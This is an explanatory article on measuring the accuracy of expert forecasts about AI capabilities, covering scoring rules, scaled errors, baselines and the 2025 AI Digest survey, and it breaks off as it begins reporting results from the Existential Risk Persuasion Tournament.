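# Measuring the skill of expert forecasts about AI capabilities across time horizons

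## Forecasts, horizons and scores

A forecast about AI capabilities states what AI systems will be able to do and when. It might predict the score that the best system will reach on a test by a certain date, or the year in which machines will first do most jobs as well as people. Some forecasts look a few months ahead and others several decades. People who study AI progress now judge these forecasts with methods that meteorologists and economists have long used.

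Take RE-Bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them) that consists of open-ended machine-learning problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks back at a survey whose participants forecast scores on RE-Bench and four other benchmarks. The RE-Bench score stood at 0.60 when they answered. Somebody who wants to know how good AI systems will get at these problems can put the question in three forms:

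1. What will the best RE-Bench score be on 31 December? The answer is a value on a date, such as 0.9.
2. How likely is it that some system will have scored 1.0 or more by 31 December? The answer is a probability, such as 30%.
3. When will a system first score 1.0? A full answer is a distribution over dates, perhaps 30% by the end of this year, another 30% during next year and the remaining 40% spread over later years.

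The three forms of question are linked because the best score so far can never fall. If Y(t) is the best score up to date t, and T is the date on which the best score first reaches 1.0, then P(T ≤ t) = P(Y(t) ≥ 1.0). A forecaster who gave a full distribution of the best score for every date would therefore have answered all three questions. Hardly anyone does this, and people often give inconsistent answers to different forms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, reports that a change of framing can move estimates of the same milestone by ten to fifteen years.

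The same review describes who makes these forecasts. AI researchers answer large surveys, including one in 2023 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. Smaller expert panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answer more detailed questions. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Online platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool forecasts from many participants. Experts know the systems but, as Sarma and colleagues point out, have no track record on the arrival of human-level AI. The platforms have good track records, but on short-term, well-specified questions.

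### Horizon

The horizon of a forecast is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. A forecast made on 1 February of the best RE-Bench score on 31 December has a horizon of eleven months.

This is a different quantity from the time a question stays open. Suppose a platform opens the RE-Bench question on 1 January and closes it on 1 March. The question is open for two months, but the forecasts on it have horizons of between ten and twelve months. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, keeps the two apart by taking the pooled forecast at the moment each question closed and counting the time from there to the question's resolution, the ruling on what happened. (A ruling sometimes comes late, so this can slightly overstate the horizon.)

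The scores that platforms publish are less helpful for measuring how accuracy changes with the horizon, because they average over long and short horizons. GJ Open, a crowd-forecasting site, scores a participant's standing forecast every day and reports the average, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a similar average over the life of the question. Separating the horizons requires the individual forecasts and their dates.

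When a forecast is about an arrival date, nobody knows the target date in advance, so an analyst can read the distribution at chosen dates. One forecast then gives probabilities with different horizons. For example, the probability of arrival by the end of 2040 has a horizon ten years longer than the probability of arrival by the end of 2030.

### Four scores

In all four scores below, lower is better. The absolute error applies to a single number x when the outcome is y:

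absolute error = |x − y|

A forecast of 0.9 on RE-Bench has an error of 0.2 if the best score turns out to be 1.1. This error is in the target's units, so averaging it with an error in percentage points on another benchmark makes little sense. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units.

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability p for a yes/no question, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not:

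Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster who says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. GJ Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so the same forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing published Brier scores needs to check for this factor of two.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability p that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

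logarithmic score = −log₂ p

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and each halving of p adds one bit. The loss is 0.51 bits if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 70%, 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. Metaculus uses natural logarithms and the opposite sign, so its score for the same 1% forecast is −4.6, and dividing by −0.693 converts this to bits. For forecasts of a quantity such as a benchmark score, the probability density at the outcome replaces p. The loss then depends on the units of measurement, but the difference between two forecasters' losses does not.

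A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, which makes their average score infinite too. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare four sets of solar-flare forecasts, and the Korean Space Weather Agency's set has an infinite mean logarithmic score. Yet the agency's Brier score of 0.184 is better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. Metaculus avoids the problem by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions.

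The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a whole distribution over a number or a date. F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y ≤ x and 0 otherwise:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the arrival of an AI milestone between the start of 2028 and the start of 2038, and it arrives at the start of 2030. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is 1.7 years. A second forecaster who puts all probability on the midpoint, the start of 2033, scores 3 years, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error.

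Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give a useful second reading of the formula: the CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is x or less", added up over every x. For an arrival date, that means scoring the question "will it have happened by this date?" at every possible date and summing the results. They also give an equivalent form,

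CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

in which X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The left-hand term is the average miss. The right-hand term gives back some of the penalty for spread, so a forecaster who admits to being unsure does not pay the full average miss.

### Proper scoring

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the one the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. If S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for a forecaster who believes Q and states P, the rule is proper when S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs.

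For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. The logarithmic score and the CRPS are strictly proper too.

A plausible rule can easily fail the test. Metaculus gives the example of a reward equal to the probability that the forecaster placed on the correct outcome. Exaggerating always raises the average reward under this rule. In the Metaculus example, the question is whether a fair die will show a six. Stating the true probability of 17% gives an average reward of 0.72, while stating 5% gives 0.80.

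Averaging scores over time can also make a proper scoring rule improper. A question such as "will any system score 1.0 before 2030?" can resolve as yes on any day, but as no only at the end. If a platform averaged scores only up to the day of resolution, participants could gain by starting with a forecast near 100% and lowering it later. Metaculus therefore assigns a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so some people who were right receive oddly small scores.

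Single-number forecasts also need a score that matches what the forecaster was asked for. Pohle (2020) explains in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that squared error rewards forecasters for stating the mean of their distribution, while the quantile score rewards them for stating a chosen quantile. For the median, the quantile score is half the absolute error. The distinction matters for AI arrival dates, whose distributions often have a long tail of late years that pulls the mean well past the median. If a survey asks only for a "best guess", it is unclear whether respondents gave a mean or a median.

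Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, no matter how much data there is. The solar-flare forecasts are an example. An analyst should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, seven in ten of the events to which they give a 70% probability should occur. Discrimination is how well their probabilities separate events that are likely to happen from those that are not. Meteorologists call this "resolution", but on forecasting platforms that word means the ruling on a question. Pohle treats discrimination as a measure of how much information a forecast gives about the outcome beyond the long-run average.

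Calibrated forecasts are of very little use if they don't discriminate between events that happen and events that don't. If forty of a hundred questions about whether AI systems will pass various thresholds by the end of the year turn out yes, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 70% for fifty of the questions, of which thirty-five turn out yes, and 10% for the other fifty, of which five do. Only the second forecaster helps someone decide which thresholds to prepare for.

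A formula that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy divides the average score into parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, the share of events that happened. Here, using the Brier score, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The table adds a third forecaster, who makes the same split as the second but overconfidently says 90% where 70% would be right.

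| Forecast | Miscalibration (Brier) | Discrimination (Brier) | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

The overconfident forecaster is miscalibrated but still beats the constant 40% forecast on both scores. The comparison gives the constant forecast an advantage, because its 40% is the base rate, which nobody knows until the questions have resolved. The base rate is hard to guess beforehand for AI thresholds, which may be crossed much faster in one year than in the year before.

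### Three separate questions

Anyone judging a forecast should ask separately how large its error is, whether it beats a baseline, and whether it carries information at the given horizon, because a forecast can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

A forecast can have a small error simply because the target was easy to predict. If the best system already scores 97% on a benchmark, the top score can rise by at most three points, so almost any sensible forecast will be close. Skill scores address this by measuring how much a forecast improves on a baseline, a simple rule such as assuming no change or a continued trend. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Metaculus reports a score against a flat baseline that gives every outcome the same probability, which is not hard to beat, while GJ Open compares each participant with the median score of the crowd. Older long-range forecasts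 often can't be compared with any baseline. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that most of the past forecasting exercises it examined allowed no such comparison, which makes it hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were.

Information is separate from calibration, and it usually shrinks as the horizon grows. Pohle examined inflation and growth forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration, but much less information in forecasts for the next quarter than in those for the current one. The maximum informative horizon is the longest horizon at which forecasts still contain any information.

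A forecast can also be informative even when it is less accurate than a baseline. Suppose every benchmark score rises by six points in a year, and a forecaster predicts each one exactly ten points too low. The forecaster's average error is ten points, while the no-change rule's is six. But a reader who knew about the bias could add ten points to each forecast and get every score right.

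## Scaled errors

In the forecasting survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast missed the best RE-Bench score by 0.03. It missed the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by 7.1 percentage points, and the combined revenue of three AI companies by $14.4 billion. Revenue would dominate an average of these errors if it were measured in billions of dollars, but not if it were measured in trillions. Forecasts of how long a task AI agents can complete would add another unit, hours.

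Pooling errors is risky even when the units match. The survey also asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the median forecast was 1.4 points too high. That would be an excellent forecast for a benchmark whose scores rose by forty points in the year, but public concern rose by only a quarter of a point.

Percentage errors, which divide the forecast's error by the outcome, remove the units but only make sense if zero has a fixed meaning. On RE-Bench, zero is the performance of the code that the AI system receives at the start, so different starter code would change every percentage error. Even when zero has a natural meaning, the percentage error can depend on whether results are stated as success rates or failure rates. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was that the best system would solve 88% of the problems,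 and it solved 80.9%, so the forecast was 9% too high. As a failure rate, the forecast was 12% and the outcome was 19.1%, so the forecast was 37% too low.

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, describe further faults of percentage errors, using sales forecasts for 412 household products. Small outcomes can produce very large percentage errors, which dominate the average. Percentage errors can also favour methods that forecast low, since a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage.

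### The mean absolute scaled error

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing each error by the typical error of a naive forecast on past data. Their naive forecast is that the next value will equal the last one. If Y₁ to Yₙ are the past values, F is the forecast and Y the outcome, then

scaled error = (Y − F) / [ (1/(n − 1)) Σ |Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁| ],

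with the sum running from t = 2 to n. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average of these errors with their signs removed. A MASE of 0.5 means that the forecasts missed by half as much, on average, as the no-change forecast missed one step ahead in the past.

Hyndman and Koehler favored the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) mainly because, of the many accuracy measures they compared, it was the only scale-free one they could use on all three of their test series. These were ordinary series: one from a forecasting competition, Walt Disney's monthly stock returns and the monthly sales of a lubricant. They contain zeros, negative values or repeated values, which can make other scale-free measures unusable. MASE fails only if all the past values are the same.

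Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds a statistical reason for using scaled errors. Economists commonly compare two forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which takes the difference between their losses in each period and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the forecasters are equally accurate, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, but only if the losses have a finite mean and variance. Absolute scaled errors meet this condition whenever the absolute errors do, because the analyst divides every error in a series by the same number. Percentage errors and errors divided by the no-change error of the same period don't meet it, because the divisor can come very close to zero.

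Franses checked this by simulation. In each of 10,000 repetitions, he generated a series driven by two variables and gave each of two forecasting models only one of the variables. The test statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, but its distribution was far from normal for the other three measures. Each repetition used a thousand one-step-ahead forecasts, whereas AI surveys typically provide one forecast per question at a much longer horizon. Franses's result therefore supports using MASE, but it does not make the test usable on such survey data.

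Davydenko and Fildes find two weaknesses in MASE. A series that barely moved in the past has a tiny denominator, so its scaled error can dominate the average. Arithmetic averaging also overrates the naive forecast. If a forecaster halves the naive error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the naive forecast look better, though neither forecast has an overall advantage in relative terms. The geometric mean is 1, and for this reason they recommend a weighted geometric mean.

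### Forecasts several years ahead

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in four successive years were 10, 18, 30 and 38. An expert then forecasts 60 for three years later, and the outcome is 75. The past yearly changes were 8, 12 and 8, which average 9.33. The expert missed by 15, so the scaled error is 15/9.33 = 1.61.

The expert did better than someone who assumed no change, who would have forecast 38 and missed by 37. The expert missed by 15, which is 15/37 = 0.41 of the no-change error.

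The denominator is a one-year error, but the forecast is for three years ahead. The no-change error grows with the horizon h, in proportion to h if the series rises steadily and roughly in proportion to √h if it wanders without a trend. On a benchmark that rises by ten points every year, an expert who always misses by a quarter of the change has a scaled error of 0.25 at one year and 2.5 at ten years. A graph of MASE against the horizon would show accuracy falling sharply, even though the expert's error is always a quarter of the no-change error. Hyndman and Koehler plot MASE by horizon with a one-step denominator, but they correctly interpret a value of 2 as twice the typical one-step error.

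A better comparison for long horizons matches the two errors. For forecasts made at several dates t, all with horizon h, the horizon-matched ratio is

r(h) = Σ |Yₜ₊ₕ − Fₜ₊ₕ| / Σ |Yₜ₊ₕ − Yₜ|.

A value below 1 means that the forecasts beat the no-change forecast over the same period. Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, is the same comparison with squared errors:

U(h) = √[ Σ (Yₜ₊ₕ − Fₜ₊ₕ)² / Σ (Yₜ₊ₕ − Yₜ)² ].

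Theil used the letter U for more than one statistic, so published values need checking against their definition. r and U are identical for a single forecast, but U gives large misses more weight when there are several. If the expert in the example had made another three-year forecast and missed by 3 points when the score rose by 20, r would be 0.32 and U would be 0.36.

An analyst could instead divide the error by a past change over a period as long as the forecast horizon. The example contains one past three-year change, from 10 to 38, so the scaled error would be 15/28 = 0.54. This denominator is known before the outcome, so the outcome cannot shrink it. However, it requires a record longer than the horizon, and few AI benchmarks have one for horizons of several years.

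With only one forecast per question, the horizon-matched ratio is the kind of relative error that Hyndman and Koehler reject, because its mean is undefined when the denominator can be close to zero. Adding up the errors of many forecasts before dividing largely solves this problem, but that isn't possible in an annual survey with new questions each year.

### How the error of a technology trend grows

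The no-change forecast is a poor guide to how fast errors should grow when a technology improves steadily. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for a forecast that continues the trend. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes and extends the line τ years ahead. The forecast error then has two parts:

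error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks,

where μ̂ is the estimate. The future shocks contribute a variance of τK². The variance of μ̂ is K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ years turns this into τ²K²/m. Farmer and Lafond divide the error by K̂, the standard deviation of the same m past changes, and obtain

E[(error/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m), for m > 3.

The fraction at the front accounts for K̂ also being an estimate. With five past changes, the square root of this expression is 1.5 at one year, 7.7 at ten years and 14.1 at twenty. With sixteen past changes, it is 1.1, 4.3 and 7.2 at the same horizons. Shocks account for most of the error until the horizon is longer than the past record, after which the error in the estimated rate matters more.

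Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel more slowly than independent ones would. A version of the formula that allows for this, with a correlation parameter of 0.63 chosen to fit the errors, matched them well at almost all horizons. The errors also fell roughly as expected when Farmer and Lafond raised m from 4 to 16.

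The test slightly favors trend extrapolation because Farmer and Lafond dropped thirteen of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which technologies those would be. Even so, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

AI benchmarks fit the formula badly. The four yearly scores in the example above give only three changes, and with so few the expected squared error has no finite value. Monthly data would give more changes, but most would be zero, with a jump whenever a strong new model appeared. A best-so-far score also never falls, and most benchmarks stop at 100%, whereas the logarithm of a cost can move freely in both directions. The formula is more suitable for revenue and prices.

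### The 2025 AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which was run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The questions were about the end of 2025, so the horizons were eleven to thirteen months. After filtering, 421 forecasters remained. Every question was optional, and 317 to 380 people answered each numerical one. The survey page showed the best result so far for each benchmark.

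Most of the forecasters came through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The group was closer to the field than the general public, but most were not senior researchers.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that each forecaster gave a median and that the group forecast is the median of those medians. The table compares the group forecast with the no-change forecast, and the ratio is the group forecast's error divided by the no-change forecast's error. Cybench consists of hacking-competition tasks, OSWorld of simple computer tasks and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics problems. Revenue is the annualised total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

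| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | No-change error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 25.9 | 0.27 |
| Cybench (%) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 47 | 0.43 |
| OSWorld (%) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 48.1 | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath (%) | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 38.7 | 0.02 |
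| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 25.7 | 0.56 |
| Public concern (%) | 0.38 | 2 | 0.625 | 1.375 | 0.245 | 5.6 |

The median forecast beat no change on six of the seven questions, often by a wide margin. That is a low bar for benchmarks that nearly everybody expected to rise, and a continued trend would be a harder baseline. (Some targets also shifted during the year: the RE-Bench outcome, for instance, covers only five of the seven tasks.)

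The arithmetic mean of the seven ratios is 1.03, which would suggest that the forecasters were no better than the no-change rule. The mean is this high only because of the ratio for public concern. The geometric mean is 0.27, but when each question has only one forecast, a single exact hit would make it zero. The median is also 0.27 and has neither problem.

The ratio of 5.6 for public concern is sensitive to small changes in the polling figure. In a poll of a thousand people, a rise of 0.245 points is two or three respondents. The outcome of 0.625% averages several months of polls, while the December 2025 figure was 1%, according to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey. With 1% as the outcome, the ratio falls to 1.6, which means the forecasters still did worse than a forecast of no change, but by far less.

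### Which starting value?

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. If the no-change forecast starts from that score instead of the 55% in the table, its error is only 9.2 points, and the ratio for the median forecast rises from 0.27 to 0.77. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's score because the model had five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%, which gives a ratio of 0.38. But many forecasters knew about o3's result, and a sensible no-change forecaster would have used it too.

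*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a more extreme case on the same benchmark. It forecast a score of 85% by the middle of that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the starting point was 72% and the best actual score was 74.5%. The forecast missed by 10.5 points and the score rose by 2.5, so the ratio is 10.5/2.5 = 4.2. The forecast was clearly too high, but the ratio is so large partly because the score hardly changed.

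Scaled errors can also mislead when they pool forecasts made before and after a jump in scores, as with FrontierMath. The best score was 2% before o3 was announced and about 24% afterward. Of the 413 forecasters on the survey's leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was around 30 points below the outcome and the later group's around 10 points above it. The ratios are roughly 0.8 and 0.6 when measured from the best score each group knew about. The pooled median happened to fall between the two medians and almost exactly on the outcome, so its ratio of 0.02 makes both groups look much more accurate than they were.

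A wrong starting value can also change the forecast itself. The survey page gave a revenue of $4.7 billion, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated revenue at the end of 2024 as $6.4 billion. Using that estimate in the denominator raises the ratio from 0.56 to 0.60. But Cotra recalls that she probably reached her forecast by multiplying the figure on the page by a growth factor, and many of the written explanations that Epoch AI read suggest the same method. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the page. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.4 instead gives a forecast of $21.8 billion and a ratio of 0.36.

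### Scales and ceilings

For a quantity that people forecast by multiplying, a logarithmic scale is more natural. The revenue ratio then becomes

ln(30.4/16) / ln(30.4/4.7) = 0.64/1.87 = 0.34,

compared with 0.56 in dollars. The forecasters missed more than half of the extra dollars but only about a third of the growth on the logarithmic scale.

Benchmark percentages have a floor and a ceiling, so they are often converted to log-odds, ln(p/(100 − p)) for a score of p%, which stretch the scale near both ends. A move from 90% to 95% then counts for more than a move from 50% to 55%, which is appropriate if the last problems are the hardest. The next table gives the ratios for different starting values, using log-odds for the benchmarks and logarithms for revenue and public concern.

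| Question | Starting value | Ratio on the original scale | Ratio on the transformed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| Cybench | 35% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Cybench | 45% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
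| Revenue | $4.7 billion | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Revenue | $6.4 billion | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Public concern | 0.38% | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 7.9 | 3.5 |

(The 45% for Cybench is a result for OpenAI's o1 model that the organisers did not know about when they wrote the survey.)

SWE-bench Verified is the only question where the choice of starting value and scale changes whether the median forecast beats a no-change forecast. With a starting value of 55% and errors measured on the original scale, the median forecast's error is almost three-quarters smaller than the no-change error. With a starting value of 71.7% and errors measured in log-odds, it is slightly larger.

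Such a reversal can happen only when the forecast overshoots. If a forecast lies between the starting value and the outcome, it is closer to the outcome than the starting value is on any scale that keeps the values in order. The median forecasts for RE-Bench, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath and revenue all fell short of their outcomes, so they beat a forecast of no change on every such scale, though the size of their advantage depends on the scale.

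Ceilings also make it too easy to beat the no-change forecast. Cybench started at 35% and ended at 82%, so the outcome was 47 points from the start but only 18 from the ceiling. A forecast of 100% would have had a ratio of 0.38, slightly better than the median forecast. The outcomes on OSWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55%, were also closer to 100% than to the starting value. On these three benchmarks, any forecast of a rise would have beaten no change, so a ratio below 1 shows only that the forecasters expected progress.

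When scores approach a benchmark's maximum, the ratio penalizes small errors too heavily. If the best score rises from 97% to 98%, a forecast of 99% is off by only one point but does no better than a forecast of no change. The practical ceiling may also be below 100%, because some problems are faulty. All the models that Epoch AI has run on SWE-bench Verified have together solved 87% of its problems, so for the median forecast of 88% to be correct, a single system had to solve slightly more than all of them combined. If the ceiling were 90% instead of 100%, the ratio calculated in log-odds from the starting score of 71.7% would rise from 1.07 to 1.95.

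The forecasts can also be checked against the forecasters' uncertainty ranges, which requires neither a starting value nor a choice of scale. Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and slightly more than a third of those who answered each question did so. Epoch AI found that the outcome fell inside about 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. By this measure, revenue was the biggest surprise, and public concern was no more surprising than Cybench, even though it has by far the worst ratio. Each percentage is based on a single outcome, so the 58% may reflect one unusual year for AI revenue more than general overconfidence.

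## Skill compared with a simple rule

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by 0.27 times as much as the no-change forecast, so it removed 73% of the no-change error. Meteorologists call this share a skill score, and they calculate it for any baseline and most scoring rules:

skill score = 1 − (mean score of the forecast) / (mean score of the baseline).

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that does as well as the baseline has 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative score. The forecaster in the first section who said either 70% or 10% had a mean Brier score of 0.15. Always forecasting the base rate of 40% would have scored 0.24, so the forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375. Against a baseline that always says 50%, which would have scored 0.25, the skill score is 0.40.

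When the baseline is the base rate, Murphy's formula turns the skill score into

skill score = (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones therefore has no skill. The overconfident forecaster, who said 90% when 70% would have been right, still has a skill score of 0.07/0.24 = 0.29.

Analysts need to average the forecaster's scores and the baseline's scores over all questions before dividing one average by the other. Averaging a separate skill score for each question rewards dishonest forecasts, even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%, and both the forecaster and the baseline estimate it correctly. The forecaster's expected skill score is 0 if they report 10%, but 0.88 if they report 0.14%. The baseline's penalty is tiny when the event doesn't happen, so dividing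 by it magnifies any improvement.

A skill score can mislead even when it is calculated from average scores, if the baseline's average is very small. Suppose the baseline gives 1% to events that never happen and a forecaster gives them 5%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.0001 and the forecaster's is 0.0025, so the forecaster's skill score is −24, although both forecasts were very good. The difference between the two Brier scores, 0.0024, is a better summary here.

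### Four baselines for one forecast

The previous section's invented benchmark had yearly scores of 10, 18, 30 and 38. The expert forecast a score of 60 for three years later, but the outcome was 75, an error of 15 points. The table compares this error with those of four kinds of baseline, one of which has two versions.

| Baseline | Its forecast | Its error | Expert's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
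| No change | 38 | 37 | 0.59 |
| Continued trend (9.33 points a year) | 66 | 9 | −0.67 |
| Base rate (average past score) | 24 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Uniform distribution from 0 to 100 (midpoint) | 50 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Uniform distribution from 38 to 100 (midpoint) | 69 | 6 | −1.50 |

The expert easily beats a forecast of no change but loses to one that continues the trend, though a trend can be continued in more than one way. Continuing only the last year's rise of 8 points gives 62, which is 13 points too low. Continuing the average percentage growth gives 144, which is impossible. Continuing a straight line in log-odds gives 77, which is about 2 points too high.

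The base rate is hard to outperform on quantities that move around a fairly stable average, such as inflation. It makes little sense for a best-so-far score, whose past average is never above its current value. It is more useful for yes/no questions, where it is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. An analyst might count how often the best score on a benchmark has doubled within three years, but would have to decide which benchmarks are similar enough to include.

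A uniform distribution, like the flat baseline that Metaculus uses, is meant to represent ignorance, but its forecast depends on the range chosen. Anyone who knows that the best score cannot fall would start the range at 38, and that alone is enough for the midpoint to beat the expert's forecast. Scoring the whole distribution with the CRPS, where lower is better, gives 14.6 points for the wide range and 5.7 for the narrow one. The expert's single number scores 15, slightly worse than even the wide range, partly because it expresses no uncertainty.

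The skill scores of real forecasts are just as sensitive to the choice of rule. Four benchmarks in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed had percentage scores: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. The median forecasts missed by 40.4 points in total and the no-change forecast by 159.7, which gives a skill score of 0.75. A rule that predicts each outcome to be halfway between the starting score and 100% would have missed by 38.6 points in total, which gives the forecasters a skill score of −0.05. That doesn't show that the forecasters knew nothing, because anyone who tries enough rules on four known outcomes will find one that does well.

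### What the baseline may use

A baseline is a fair comparison only if someone could have issued it on the same day as the forecast. Economists must take particular care here because statistical agencies revise their figures after publication. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) compares the median of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with no-change forecasts based on the most recent figures available on the day of issue. It measures outcomes using the figures as they stood in May 2010. From 1995 to early 2010, the survey median beat the traditional no-change forecast at every horizon.

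AI data are also revised later. If a no-change forecast of AI companies' revenue starts from Epoch AI's later estimate instead of the figure on the AI Digest survey page, it uses information that participants didn't have.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of rule. The 40% base rate in the Brier example was known only in hindsight. Somebody who had guessed 25% beforehand and stated it every time would have scored 0.2625, and the forecaster's skill score against that baseline would be 0.43 instead of 0.375. Similarly, an analyst who fits several trends to the invented benchmark and picks the log-odds line because it landed on 77 has used the outcome to choose the baseline. Writing down the rule, the data source and the scale before the outcomes arrive prevents this.

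### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a comparison of forecasts with two simple rules across several fields, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks. One aim was to find out whether forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions is related to their beliefs about long-run risks.

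*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes, reports that participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and participants also had an incentive to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved superforecasters and experts towards each other.

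By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Since participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, the horizons were all shorter than three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the main results in standard deviations of accuracy:

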